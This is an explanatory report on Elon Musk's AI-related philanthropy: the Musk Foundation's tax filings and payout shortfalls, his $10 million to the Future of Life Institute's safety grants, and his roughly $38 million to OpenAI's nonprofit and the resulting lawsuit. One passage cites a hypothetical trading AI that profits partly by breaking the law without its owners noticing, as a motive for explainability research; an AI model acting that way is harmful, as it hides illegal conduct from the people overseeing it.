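# Elon Musk's AI safety philanthropy and the Musk Foundation

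## What is the Musk Foundation, who runs it, and what do its tax filings show?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was one of the first people to put large sums into AI safety, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend and preventing serious harm from them. In January 2015 he committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, and from 2016 to 2020 he gave about $38 million to OpenAI's nonprofit. In 2023 he founded xAI, a company that builds frontier AI. His main charity is the Musk Foundation. US law requires the foundation, but not Musk himself, to publish its finances every year, so it is the natural place to start looking for his AI giving.

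The Musk Foundation is a private foundation, which in the United States means a charity that gets its money mainly from one donor or family and usually passes it on to other charities. Musk and his brother Kimbal set it up in December 2001. *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025* (Tronco, 2026) reports that it held about $16 billion at the end of 2025, which puts it among the largest private foundations in the world. It has no employees. The Economist counted 33 words on its website in an October 2026 article, which ran in Italian as Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026). The website mentions AI safety alongside causes like renewable energy and space exploration.

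The foundation was tiny for about fifteen years. Musk started it with roughly $2 million of eBay shares, after eBay bought the payments company PayPal and he made more than $175 million on the sale. The New York Times reported this history in a March 2024 investigation, which The Nightly republished as *Elon Musk Has a Giant Charity. Its Money Stays Close to Home*. In 2014, when Forbes put Musk's fortune above $10 billion, his foundation had $40,121 in the bank.

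Musk then gave the foundation Tesla shares worth $254 million in 2016, $5.7 billion at the end of 2021 and about $2 billion in 2022. He disclosed the 2021 gift without naming the recipient, and Alexander (2022) reported a year later, from a tax filing, that it had gone to his own foundation. Since then, most of the growth in the foundation's assets has come from Tesla's rising share price. In 2024 Musk added only 178,000 shares, worth $73.9 million, and the foundation gave away a record sum, but its assets still rose from about $9.5 billion to $14.7 billion.

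### Who runs it

Most of what outsiders know about the foundation comes from Form 990-PF, the public tax return that every US private foundation files each year, with its officers, assets and grants. The form's official title is a mouthful, and the document that matters most here is the Musk Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2024. It names three people:

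- Elon Musk, president and director, one hour a week on average
- Jared Birchall, secretary, treasurer and director, one hour a week
- Matilda Simon, director, 0.1 hours a week, which is six minutes

None of the directors is paid. Birchall heads Musk's family office, the private firm that manages his money and affairs, and has testified about the OpenAI gifts. He also runs The Foundation, a separate Texas charity that funds a school in Bastrop, near Austin, and receives most of the Musk Foundation's grants. Simon works at the family office too. Crooks and Liars (2025), a partisan blog, quotes The New York Times calling her "another family-office aide". The board therefore consists of Musk and two people who work for him.

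The foundation spent $420,031 on operating costs in 2024, less than 0.1% of what it gave away. The largest contractor bill was $64,746, for accounting. This low overhead means that nobody has the job of finding grantees or checking on them, though it would normally count in a charity's favour. For grants where the law requires follow-up, the foundation wrote that it had not verified the reports it received because it had no reason to doubt them.

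The board has hardly changed. The 2025 return lists the same three directors, and Musk again reported about an hour a week. The foundation's return for July to December 2020 lists Simon as Matilda Simon-Ferrigno, with zero hours.

A search on the Musk Foundation's current tax number, 85-2133087, turns up nothing before July 2020, so it misses the early AI gifts. Earlier returns are under 77-0587507, the number of the old foundation, a California corporation that merged into a new Texas entity in 2020. Intellispect's *Musk Foundation*, a profile built from tax-agency data, lists only Musk and Birchall as officers for the last fiscal year under the old number.

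### How much the foundation has to give away

A private foundation has to distribute roughly 5% of its investment assets for each year, and it has until the end of the following year to do so before a penalty tax applies. This is the minimum payout. News stories often describe it as 5% of whatever the foundation owns, which gives the wrong number for the Musk Foundation by hundreds of millions of dollars. For 2024 the calculation runs as follows:

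- The foundation's securities averaged $8,854 million over the months of the year and its cash averaged $192 million, for a total of $9,046 million.
- The rules let a foundation leave out 1.5% of this as cash it needs for its charitable work. That takes off $136 million and leaves $8,910 million.
- Five percent of $8,910 million is $445.5 million.
- Subtracting $0.3 million of tax on investment income and adding back a $1 million grant that a recipient had returned gives $446.2 million due for 2024.

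The averaging matters a lot because Tesla's share price jumped late in 2024. The foundation ended the year with $14.7 billion, and 5% of that would have been about $737 million.

The foundation paid out $474.4 million in 2024, more than it was required to distribute for that year. It still had a shortfall, because payments count first toward any required amount left undistributed from the year before, and a large amount remained from 2023.

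| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Due for the year | $424.0M | $446.2M |
| Paid during the year | $236.6M | $474.4M |
| Part that cleared the previous year's remainder | $234.4M | $421.8M |
| Part that counted towards the year itself | $2.2M | $52.6M |
| Left to pay in the following year | $421.8M | $393.6M |

The foundation's giving in effect always goes towards the previous year's required minimum. In 2025 it gave away "nearly $400 million", according to Tronco, which is about what it needed to cover the $393.6 million left from 2024, though whether it covered the full amount depends on the exact figure. Almost none of that giving can have counted towards the 2025 minimum. If assets averaged $12 billion over 2025, that minimum would be about $590 million, and the foundation would have to beat its 2024 giving record by the end of December 2026 to avoid the tax.

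None of this breaks the law, because the rules give every private foundation the extra year. Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022* describes such shortfalls as relatively common. When journalists write that the foundation missed the 5% mark in 2021, 2022 and 2023, they mean it gave too little within each of those years, not that it owed a penalty. The foundation reported nothing outstanding from before 2024 on its 2024 return.

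Critics have two complaints about the arrangement. One is that it "can repeat indefinitely", as The New York Times observed in December 2025, so that a full year's worth of giving stays invested in Tesla instead of reaching a charity. Based on the numbers, I think the more serious complaint is about who gets the money when the foundation does give it away.

### Where the money went

The table below covers the grants since the merger. The old California entity paid out another $1.7 million in its last fiscal year, most of it to Fidelity Charitable. The 2022 breakdown comes from *Musk Foundation* in the grants database GrantExec, which lists the grants under 2023, although their total fits 2022.

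| Year | Total | To The Foundation | To Fidelity Charitable | Largest other gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2020 | $10.2M | none | none | Khan Academy $5M, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center $5M |
| 2021 | about $160M | not reported | not reported | St. Jude Children's Research Hospital $55M, X Prize Foundation $54M |
| 2022 | $160.5M | $99.9M | $36.1M | Khan Academy $7M |
| 2023 | $236.6M | $137.1M | $25M | X Prize Foundation $54M |
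| 2024 | $474.3M | $370.0M | $35.0M | Baylor Scott & White Healthcare $7.2M, X Prize Foundation $5.5M |
| 2025 | nearly $400M | over $310M | $20M | Regional One Health Foundation $9.4M, Slingshot Memphis $5.9M |

These totals add up to about $1.03 billion for 2021 through 2024. Several outlets have repeated a higher figure from Bloomberg, that Musk gave roughly $1.4 billion in those years. Adding 2025 brings the foundation's total to $1.4 billion, so the dates are probably wrong, unless Bloomberg counted gifts from outside the foundation.

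From 2022 to 2025, more than 70% of the money went to The Foundation, which shares a post office box in Austin with the Musk Foundation. Its stated plan is to run a science-focused primary and secondary school and eventually add a university. Most of what it receives seems to be Tesla stock, since the Musk Foundation sold only $73.5 million of securities in 2024, at almost no gain, and could hardly have paid $370 million in cash from that.

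Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026) traced the shares to The Foundation, the charity that received them, using its tax return. In the year to June 2025, The Foundation took in 1,174,780 Tesla shares worth $407.3 million, sold none of them and spent $767,579. At that rate, one year's gift would last more than 500 years. The Foundation may be saving for a new university, which would need a large endowment. But it counts as a public charity, and the 5% rule applies only to private foundations, so no law sets a deadline for spending the shares.

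Payments to Fidelity Charitable raise a similar problem. It runs donor-advised funds, which are accounts where the charity owns the money and the donor recommends grants from it. The public cannot link a grant to a donor. A payment into such an account counts towards the foundation's minimum payout as soon as it arrives, even if the money then stays in the account. On its 2024 return, the foundation confirmed that it or an insider had advisory privileges over a fund it had paid into.

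In 2024, about 50 recipients other than The Foundation and Fidelity shared about $69 million, or 15% of the total. They included disaster relief groups, Austin's Habitat for Humanity, the private Windward School in Los Angeles, and a $2.1 million prize for deciphering scrolls from Herculaneum.

A good part of the foundation's smaller giving goes to places where Musk's companies operate. Fortune (2022) reported that around 2021 it began supporting schools and nonprofits near Brownsville, Texas, the city closest to SpaceX's launch site. In 2025 it began doing the same around Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI runs its Colossus data centers. It gave Regional One Health Foundation $9.4 million for patient care there and Slingshot Memphis, which evaluates anti-poverty programmes, $5.9 million. That December it gave police in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI was pursuing a data center, $1.85 million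 for surveillance cameras, a drone system and other gear. Early in 2026 the Memphis school board considered an offer of repairs and student programmes worth about $6 million. Companies often give where they operate, and these grants may well do good, but they use a tax-exempt charity's money to buy goodwill in places where the charity's president owns a business that needs permits and the support of its neighbours.

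### AI safety on the grant lists

No AI safety organisation appears on the complete grant lists for July to December 2020, 2023 or 2024. The closest grant in 2024 is $1.5 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to "support research programs", which could cover almost any subject. The lists regularly include grants for coding lessons and school robotics, but these are unrelated to AI safety.

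For the other years, the evidence comes from press accounts, which concentrate on the big gifts. In 2022, four recipients received 92% of the money, and Inside Philanthropy describes the other major awards as disaster relief, sea turtle rehabilitation and local causes in Brownsville. Any AI safety grants that year could therefore have totaled at most $13 million. The amounts not covered by press accounts are larger for 2021 and 2025, at roughly $50 million each. Still, a reporter who found an AI safety grant from the owner of an AI company would probably have mentioned it.

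The donor-advised funds are a bigger unknown. The foundation and its predecessor have paid about $117 million into Fidelity Charitable since mid-2020, excluding 2021. That is more than twice Musk's known AI commitments of $10 million and $38 million combined. If some of that money went to an AI safety group, the public record would show a grant from Fidelity Charitable, with no mention of Musk. There is no evidence that this happened, but the filings could not rule it out.

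By 2018 Musk had given about $100 million through the foundation, roughly $75 million of it to donor-advised funds. The largest payment in 2016 was $37.8 million to a fund provider run under the Vanguard name. According to InfluenceWatch, Ruth McCambridge, the editor of Nonprofit Quarterly, criticised the payment at the time because such providers have no payout requirement and disclose little.

### The critics, and Musk's reply

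The New York Times found in March 2024 that about half of the foundation's donations in 2021 and 2022 had some tie to Musk's businesses, partners or family. Fortune (2024) summarised the examples, including donations connected to a Texas county that a SpaceX rocket had showered with debris and to a billionaire who had chartered a SpaceX flight and then fallen short of a fundraising target. The Times also wrote, in the version that ran in Deccan Herald, that the grants made after the 2016 gift "seemed to follow no coherent theme".

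An October 2026 article in The Economist called the Musk Foundation opaque and closely tied to Musk's personal interests. The article ranked it as the fifth-largest private foundation in the United States, slightly smaller than the Ford Foundation and more than twice the size of the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation discloses almost nothing about what it does.

These complaints have force because Musk could deduct the market value of the shares when he gave them away. Tax experts thought the 2021 gift alone might have saved him more than $2 billion in taxes. The public has therefore already paid for part of the foundation's giving and has some claim to see the money reach working charities.

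Musk has offered two answers over the years. The first is that giving well is hard. Tronco quotes him as saying, "It is very difficult to give money away for the reality of goodness." That is true and a decent reason to give slowly. But it is hard to reconcile with a foundation that has $16 billion, no staff and a president who spends an hour a week on it, since a donor who found the problem hard would presumably hire people to work on it.

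Musk also argues that his companies are his contribution to humanity, through Tesla's electric cars and SpaceX's space exploration. His biographer Walter Isaacson reports that Musk thinks he can do more good by leaving his money in the companies, and that he counts AI safety among their goals. The argument is at least a consistent reason for not giving away more of his fortune, which Forbes put at about $812 billion in November 2026. But it doesn't explain how the foundation handles the shares it already has, because Musk gave those up, took the deduction, and can no longer put them back into Tesla or xAI.

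## What did the $10 million for the Future of Life Institute pay for?

The $10 million helped pay for two rounds of research grants, with 37 grants in 2015 and ten in 2018, mostly to university researchers. Musk covered about $5.5 million of the first round and all $2 million of the second. The institute's announcements don't account for the other $2.5 million or so. It is also unclear whether the money came from Musk himself, his foundation or some other account.

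### From a conference to a commitment

In January 2015, volunteers did nearly all of the Future of Life Institute's work. Five people, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had founded it in March 2014. Over the first weekend of 2015, it brought AI researchers and others to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants and says Tallinn paid for the whole event. Musk, who already sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, attended.

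The meeting produced an open letter and a longer paper on research priorities. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and gathered more than 8,600 signatures during the year. The paper sorted the technical problems into verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control (if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?).

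The institute published the letter on January 12, and Musk announced his $10 million three days later. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him explaining that he had seen "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and agreed with them. He had been warning about AI in public since 2014, so the signatures probably showed him that mainstream researchers would be willing to do the work, rather than persuading him that it mattered.

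Not every signer shared his fears. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni thought that one-sided press coverage of the risks was casting doubt on the field. Both camps could sign the letter because it was mild and covered the benefits of AI as much as its pitfalls.

### How the institute chose the projects

In the first round, the institute offered $6 million of Musk's money, mostly for projects of $100,000 to $500,000 lasting up to three years. The rules excluded research that only aimed to make AI more capable. Daniel Dewey, who ran the program, compared capability research and safety research to the jobs of two engineers at a nuclear power plant, one who makes the reactor more efficient and another who makes sure it doesn't blow up (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

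The selection took about four months:

- Applicants sent a first proposal of 300 to 1,000 words by March 1, with a draft budget. Nearly 300 teams applied, and together they asked for $105 million.
- Expert reviewers chose the finalists, who sent full proposals by May 17.
- A review panel met in late June to decide the awards.
- The institute announced 37 winners on July 1, as Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, records, and planned to start most of the projects by September.

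By May a second funder, Open Philanthropy, had become interested. This grantmaker, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, read the first proposals and concluded that with $6 million the panel would have to reject good ones. It also worried that researchers who had taken a chance on a new subject would lose interest in it after a rejection. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the funding.

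Musk's conditions were part of the problem. The institute could use no more than $6 million of his money in this round, and it had to spend $2 million a year for three years. If $500,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, the remaining projects would use only $1.5 million in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million unspent. Open Philanthropy's money let the panel fund short projects without this waste, and its staff got many other applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

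It also gained a say in the selection. One of its technical advisers at the time, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He pushed for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

### Where the money went

The institute has given totals for the first round ranging from $6.5 million to $7.1 million. The 37 awards in its annual report add up to $6.70 million. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's contribution leaves about $5.5 million from Musk, or between $5.3 million and $5.9 million using the other totals. A figure slightly below the $6 million cap is about what one would expect, because his conditions made it hard to spend the full amount.

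The institute said in 2015 that it would save the other $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising. It settled on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. According to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), the institute awarded $2.0 million in July 2018 to ten of the 181 teams that had applied, which together had requested $47 million. The largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe for research on governing AI and to Marcus Hutter for a mathematical study of how to control very general AI systems. The Anh Han got $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to safety agreements.

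Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, confirms that both rounds came from the original $10 million. That leaves $2.1 million to $2.7 million. It may have gone to running costs or conferences, or Musk may never have paid it.

### What the grants were for

These five awards from 2015 give a sense of the range:

| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount |
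|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Joint Oxford–Cambridge research center on AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | AI that learns human values | $342,727 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI that explains its decisions | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, University of Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Paul Christiano, UC Berkeley | AI that acts as a human supervisor would have | $50,000 |

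Russell's project was one of three on how an AI system could learn what people want from their behavior. The aim is to avoid relying on a programmer to write down the full goal, because the system could disregard anything the programmer forgot to include.

Veloso wanted people to be able to ask a system why it did something. Vanian gives the example of a program that trades shares very profitably, partly by breaking the law. Its owners might never notice the lawbreaking from the profits alone, but they could if the program had to explain its trades. Roff studied what it would take to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control".

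Christiano proposed a compromise between approving every action a system takes and leaving it to pursue a goal on its own. The system would predict what a human operator would have done and act on that prediction. According to the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, he named two difficulties: the prediction could be wrong, and some tasks are too complex for an unaided human to judge.

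The policy center received more than a fifth of the money. It brought together Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Oxford predicted in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the world's largest research group on smarter-than-human AI. The institute closed in 2024.

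Many of the winners had ties to the people giving out the money. Russell and Francesca Rossi, who received the two largest project grants, both sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute while he helped run the program, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Musk advised the Cambridge center, according to CSER (2015). Few people worked on AI safety in 2015, so some overlap was hard to avoid. Open Philanthropy's staff attended the final panel meeting and thought the panel judged proposals on their quality, but they weren't neutral observers either, because they had friends and former colleagues among the applicants.

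### Did the program help the field?

Open Philanthropy made the most detailed assessment about a year and a half after the projects started. By then the institute had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they would probably not have happened without the program.

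The rest of the assessment was less favorable. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. These recipients might well have done similar work without the grants. Six more grants went to policy and strategy projects that Open Philanthropy would probably not have chosen. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as AI safety to get the money, which a count of papers would not show.

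By the time of this assessment, Dewey had moved to Open Philanthropy and was partly evaluating his own program. The assessment leaves out most project names to protect the researchers' reputations, so readers can't tell from it how Russell's, Veloso's or Roff's project turned out.

Some of the benefits may have been indirect. After an official at the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, he persuaded the agency to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later started a program on AI that explains itself, which is close to Veloso's subject, though Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence of a connection. If the $10 million did help bring in government funding, that could easily matter more than the papers.

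In hindsight, the program's biggest weakness is that it funded little work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks: Fuxin Li's $121,642 study of how to tell when one is about to make a mistake. Open Philanthropy noticed the gap in 2015 and suspected that the application process had contributed to it. The institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Projects received about $60,000 a year on average, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost.

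### Who paid?

In its 2015 report, the institute thanks Musk by name but doesn't identify the account he used. It also thanks the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a California charity, for managing "the donor advised fund that has enabled our grantmaking". That would explain why the institute's award lists give each amount as "recommended". The public knows that the money reached the researchers through this fund, but not who put it there.

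The Musk Foundation probably didn't make the first payments. It had almost no assets in 2014, and Musk didn't make his first large gift of shares until 2016, although he could have added cash to fund the payments. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Elon Musk's Foundation Gives $37.8M to Donor-Advised Fund* reports that the foundation made two grants in 2016 and that the larger was the payment to Vanguard's donor-advised fund, so at most one grant that year could have gone to the institute or to the Silicon Valley fund.

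InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* lists the Musk Foundation among the institute's funders, but that could be because of a later gift. The evidence weakly suggests that Musk gave the early money personally or from another account.

### Later gifts, and the institute without Musk

In 2021 the Musk Foundation gave the institute another $4 million, according to Alexander. This is the foundation's only known grant to an AI safety group since mid-2020, and it made up 2.5% of its giving that year. The grant's purpose is unclear, since the institute also works on risks from biotechnology. In 2022 several of the foundation's grantees said their main contact there was Igor Kurganov, a former professional poker player active in effective altruism. Alexander saw few other signs of the movement's influence on Musk's giving.

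The institute soon had little need for Musk's money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half the supply. The tokens brought in about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, or about 50 times Musk's original commitment.

The Future of Life Institute soon passed most of this money to other charities. Its financial statements show $372.7 million in such grants in 2022. It received about €38.5 million in donations for 2025, all but roughly €30,000 of it from the Lightcone Foundation, according to *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* reports that the institute set up Lightcone with $162.6 million. If so, Buterin's gift probably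 still provides most of the institute's funding.

Buterin has since distanced himself from the institute. He had expected it to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens, and he objects to its turn towards political campaigning on AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* shows that the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than four times Musk's whole commitment. The institute now refuses donations from any company trying to build AGI, and names Musk's SpaceXAI as an example. This rule doesn't clearly exclude a gift from Musk himself or from his foundation.

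## How much did Musk give to OpenAI's nonprofit, and by what route?

Musk gave OpenAI's nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, nearly four times what he committed to the Future of Life Institute. About a third of it paid the rent on OpenAI's offices. The money went through another charity and two donor-advised funds. Much of what the public knows about the gifts comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI for becoming a business. His case rested on the gifts, so both sides had to document them.

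The money also had a different purpose from the Future of Life Institute's safety grants, because OpenAI was a laboratory for building AI. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it in December 2015 because they wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI. They agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but OpenAI's founding certificate listed its purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology. Musk's money supported the laboratory as a whole, and the court record doesn't show separately how much OpenAI spent on safety research.

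### From $1 billion to $38 million

When OpenAI launched, it announced that its donors had jointly committed $1 billion. In a motion it filed during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) linked the figure to a proposal from Musk, though the public copy redacts his proposal. From 2016 through 2020, the nonprofit received about $133.2 million from all its donors, or 13% of the pledge.

Musk said in 2023 that he had given OpenAI's nonprofit about $100 million, which would have been three quarters of everything it received. His lawyers have put the total at about $45 million. In a January 2026 ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put it at approximately $38 million (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She listed that figure among the undisputed facts, so it is the best available. It is about 29% of OpenAI's donations in those years. The lawyers' figure is about $7 million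 higher, perhaps because it includes non-cash gifts, which OpenAI's motion discusses separately, but this is a guess.

The $38 million has two parts:

- **Rent:** $12.7 million for OpenAI's leased offices, from September 2016 to September 2020.
- **Quarterly gifts:** about $25 million, which is enough for five payments of $5 million.

The judge wrote that Musk gave $5 million per quarter "from 2016 to 2017" but did not say how many payments he made. Payments in all eight quarters would have come to $40 million, more than he gave in total, so the quarterly gifts can only have lasted a little over a year.

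Jared Birchall, who heads Musk's family office, testified that there were about 60 donations in all. Only five were quarterly gifts. Most of the 60 were probably rent, because if Musk paid it monthly, four years of rent would account for about 48 donations, averaging about $265,000 each.

### How the money travelled

OpenAI had no tax exemption of its own at first, so it used a fiscal sponsor, a tax-exempt charity that receives donations for a project that doesn't yet have its own exemption. The sponsor was YC.org, a charity connected to the startup investor Y Combinator, which Altman ran at the time. OpenAI told Musk to give through YC.org, and YC.org assured him beforehand that it could pass the money on. Legally, though, a sponsor is supposed to control the money rather than simply forward it, and the donor gives up that control in exchange for an immediate tax deduction.

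The Musk Foundation supplied $10 million of this early money in a 2016 grant to YC.org, the largest AI gift known to have come from the foundation under its own name. If this was the smaller of the foundation's two grants that year, the foundation gave the Future of Life Institute nothing directly in 2016.

Once OpenAI had its tax exemption, Musk could have paid it directly, but he instead used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. His agreements with them stated that he would no longer control the money he put in. However, neither side in the lawsuit could identify a time when YC.org or either fund failed to pass on a gift to OpenAI after he had directed it.

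The source of the money in the two accounts is less clear. The foundation paid Vanguard $37.8 million in 2016, enough to cover all of Musk's OpenAI gifts except the $10 million through YC.org. OpenAI also mentioned the foundation's minimum payout in a footnote to its discussion of the funds, just before a blacked-out passage. This suggests that at least some of the money came from the foundation, but Musk could also have contributed his own.

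In 2023, before the lawsuit, the news site TechCrunch tried to trace Musk's gifts from public filings and could tie only about $15 million to him, roughly 40% of the figure the judge later used. The foundation's tax returns listed its grant to YC.org and its payments into donor-advised funds, but not where the money went next. The lawsuit revealed much more, but nobody has gone to court over the Future of Life Institute's grants.

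### Why the quarterly gifts stopped

By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take far more money than they could raise in donations. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favor adding a for-profit company. Musk insisted that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", and on September 20 he told the others to either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

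Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar message through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

But in September, in private notes that later came out in the lawsuit, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" as well as "the economics". In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

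These notes are the best evidence Musk had. They show that Brockman wanted a for-profit company while Musk was hearing the opposite, and that Brockman knew how this would look. They also show that the founders were fighting over control. Musk's own position was not purely charitable. By February 2018 he was proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which would have tied the nonprofit to a for-profit carmaker he ran. That is hard to reconcile with his objection to funding a startup.

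Musk resigned from the board on February 20, 2018, and agreed to keep donating and advising. The $5 million gifts had already ended. He testified that he stopped them after he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". But he kept paying for the offices, which came to just under $10 million after he left, about a quarter of everything he gave OpenAI. His last payment was on September 14, 2020.

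By then the nonprofit had changed greatly. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Much of what Musk's donations had helped create therefore ended up in a company that could pay returns to investors, and he paid the organization's rent for a year and a half after that company launched.

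### Can a donor hold a charity to its promises?

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. The federal case eventually contained 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders, many of which the judge dismissed early. Musk also dropped the claim that he and OpenAI had an implied contract. The claim most relevant to philanthropy was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

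Whether a donor can enforce such terms depends on the kind of gift. Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the legal guide the judge followed, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Money given to a hospital "to support medical research" is specific enough, even though the hospital does research anyway.

OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were unrestricted. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations. In its founding certificate, OpenAI committed only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left it room to keep technology closed. In April 2020, while Musk was still paying its rent, OpenAI replaced that wording with a promise to "seek to distribute" the technology.

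The judge found enough evidence on both sides for a trial. She rejected the idea that a condition on a gift must go beyond the charity's existing mission, so Musk could in principle have given on the condition that OpenAI keep to its mission. This seems sensible, since a donor who likes a charity's mission has good reason to want the charity to keep to it. But Musk still had to prove that he set this condition when he gave, and nobody has pointed to a signed agreement that contains it.

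OpenAI also told the court that "Musk did not make any cash donations to OpenAI", because the money belonged to YC.org, Vanguard and Fidelity by the time they donated it. In OpenAI's view, Musk had taken tax benefits in return for giving up control of the money, and so had also given up any right to sue over what happened next. OpenAI added that no court had ever let a donor sue a charity over money that a donor-advised fund or fiscal sponsor had passed on.

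It relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Philip Pinkert had put money in a donor-advised fund and sued the fund over its fees. He lost because the fees hadn't taken away his right to advise on grants.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI was reading the Pinkert case too broadly. Pinkert had sued his own fund over its fees, while Musk was suing the charity that received the money. Musk also relied on his right to recommend grants, which he had kept and used. And Pinkert hadn't claimed that his gift came with restrictions. She concluded that giving through an intermediary did not end Musk's right to sue, and warned that the opposite rule would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

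The judge in Musk's lawsuit also had to decide whether donors can bring such cases. Traditionally the state attorney general was responsible for them, partly to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. In a 2005 California case, a donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, and the court let the donor sue when the university didn't fill it on the agreed terms. She took this as support for letting Musk sue too. OpenAI pointed out that California had never formally adopted the Restatement's newer, broader rule on donors.

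OpenAI had a reasonable point that Musk got the tax advantages of giving the money away for good, then went to court as someone with a continuing interest in it. But its argument would have had the odd result that a charity could make promises to a donor to get a grant, then break them without the donor being able to sue, simply because the check came from Fidelity. The ruling avoids that result, though it is one trial judge's decision and doesn't bind other courts.

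### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board, and an end to its for-profit status. None of these requests was decided, because the case depended on when he should have known enough to sue. He had three years to sue from that point and filed in August 2024, so his claims were too late if that point came before August 2021.

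| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk complains of providing "free funding" for a startup |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit company, and he doesn't reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment in it |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
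| **August 2021** | **Cutoff for a lawsuit filed in August 2024** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |

Musk said he only discovered the full extent of the change in 2023, and he had some basis for saying so. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit", and there is no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit cap was or that nearly all of the nonprofit's assets had moved. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered in 2018 whether the big donors knew about OpenAI's commercial plans.

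The jurors didn't accept this and found on May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The nine-person jury was unanimous, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Its verdict was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but the judge adopted it. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

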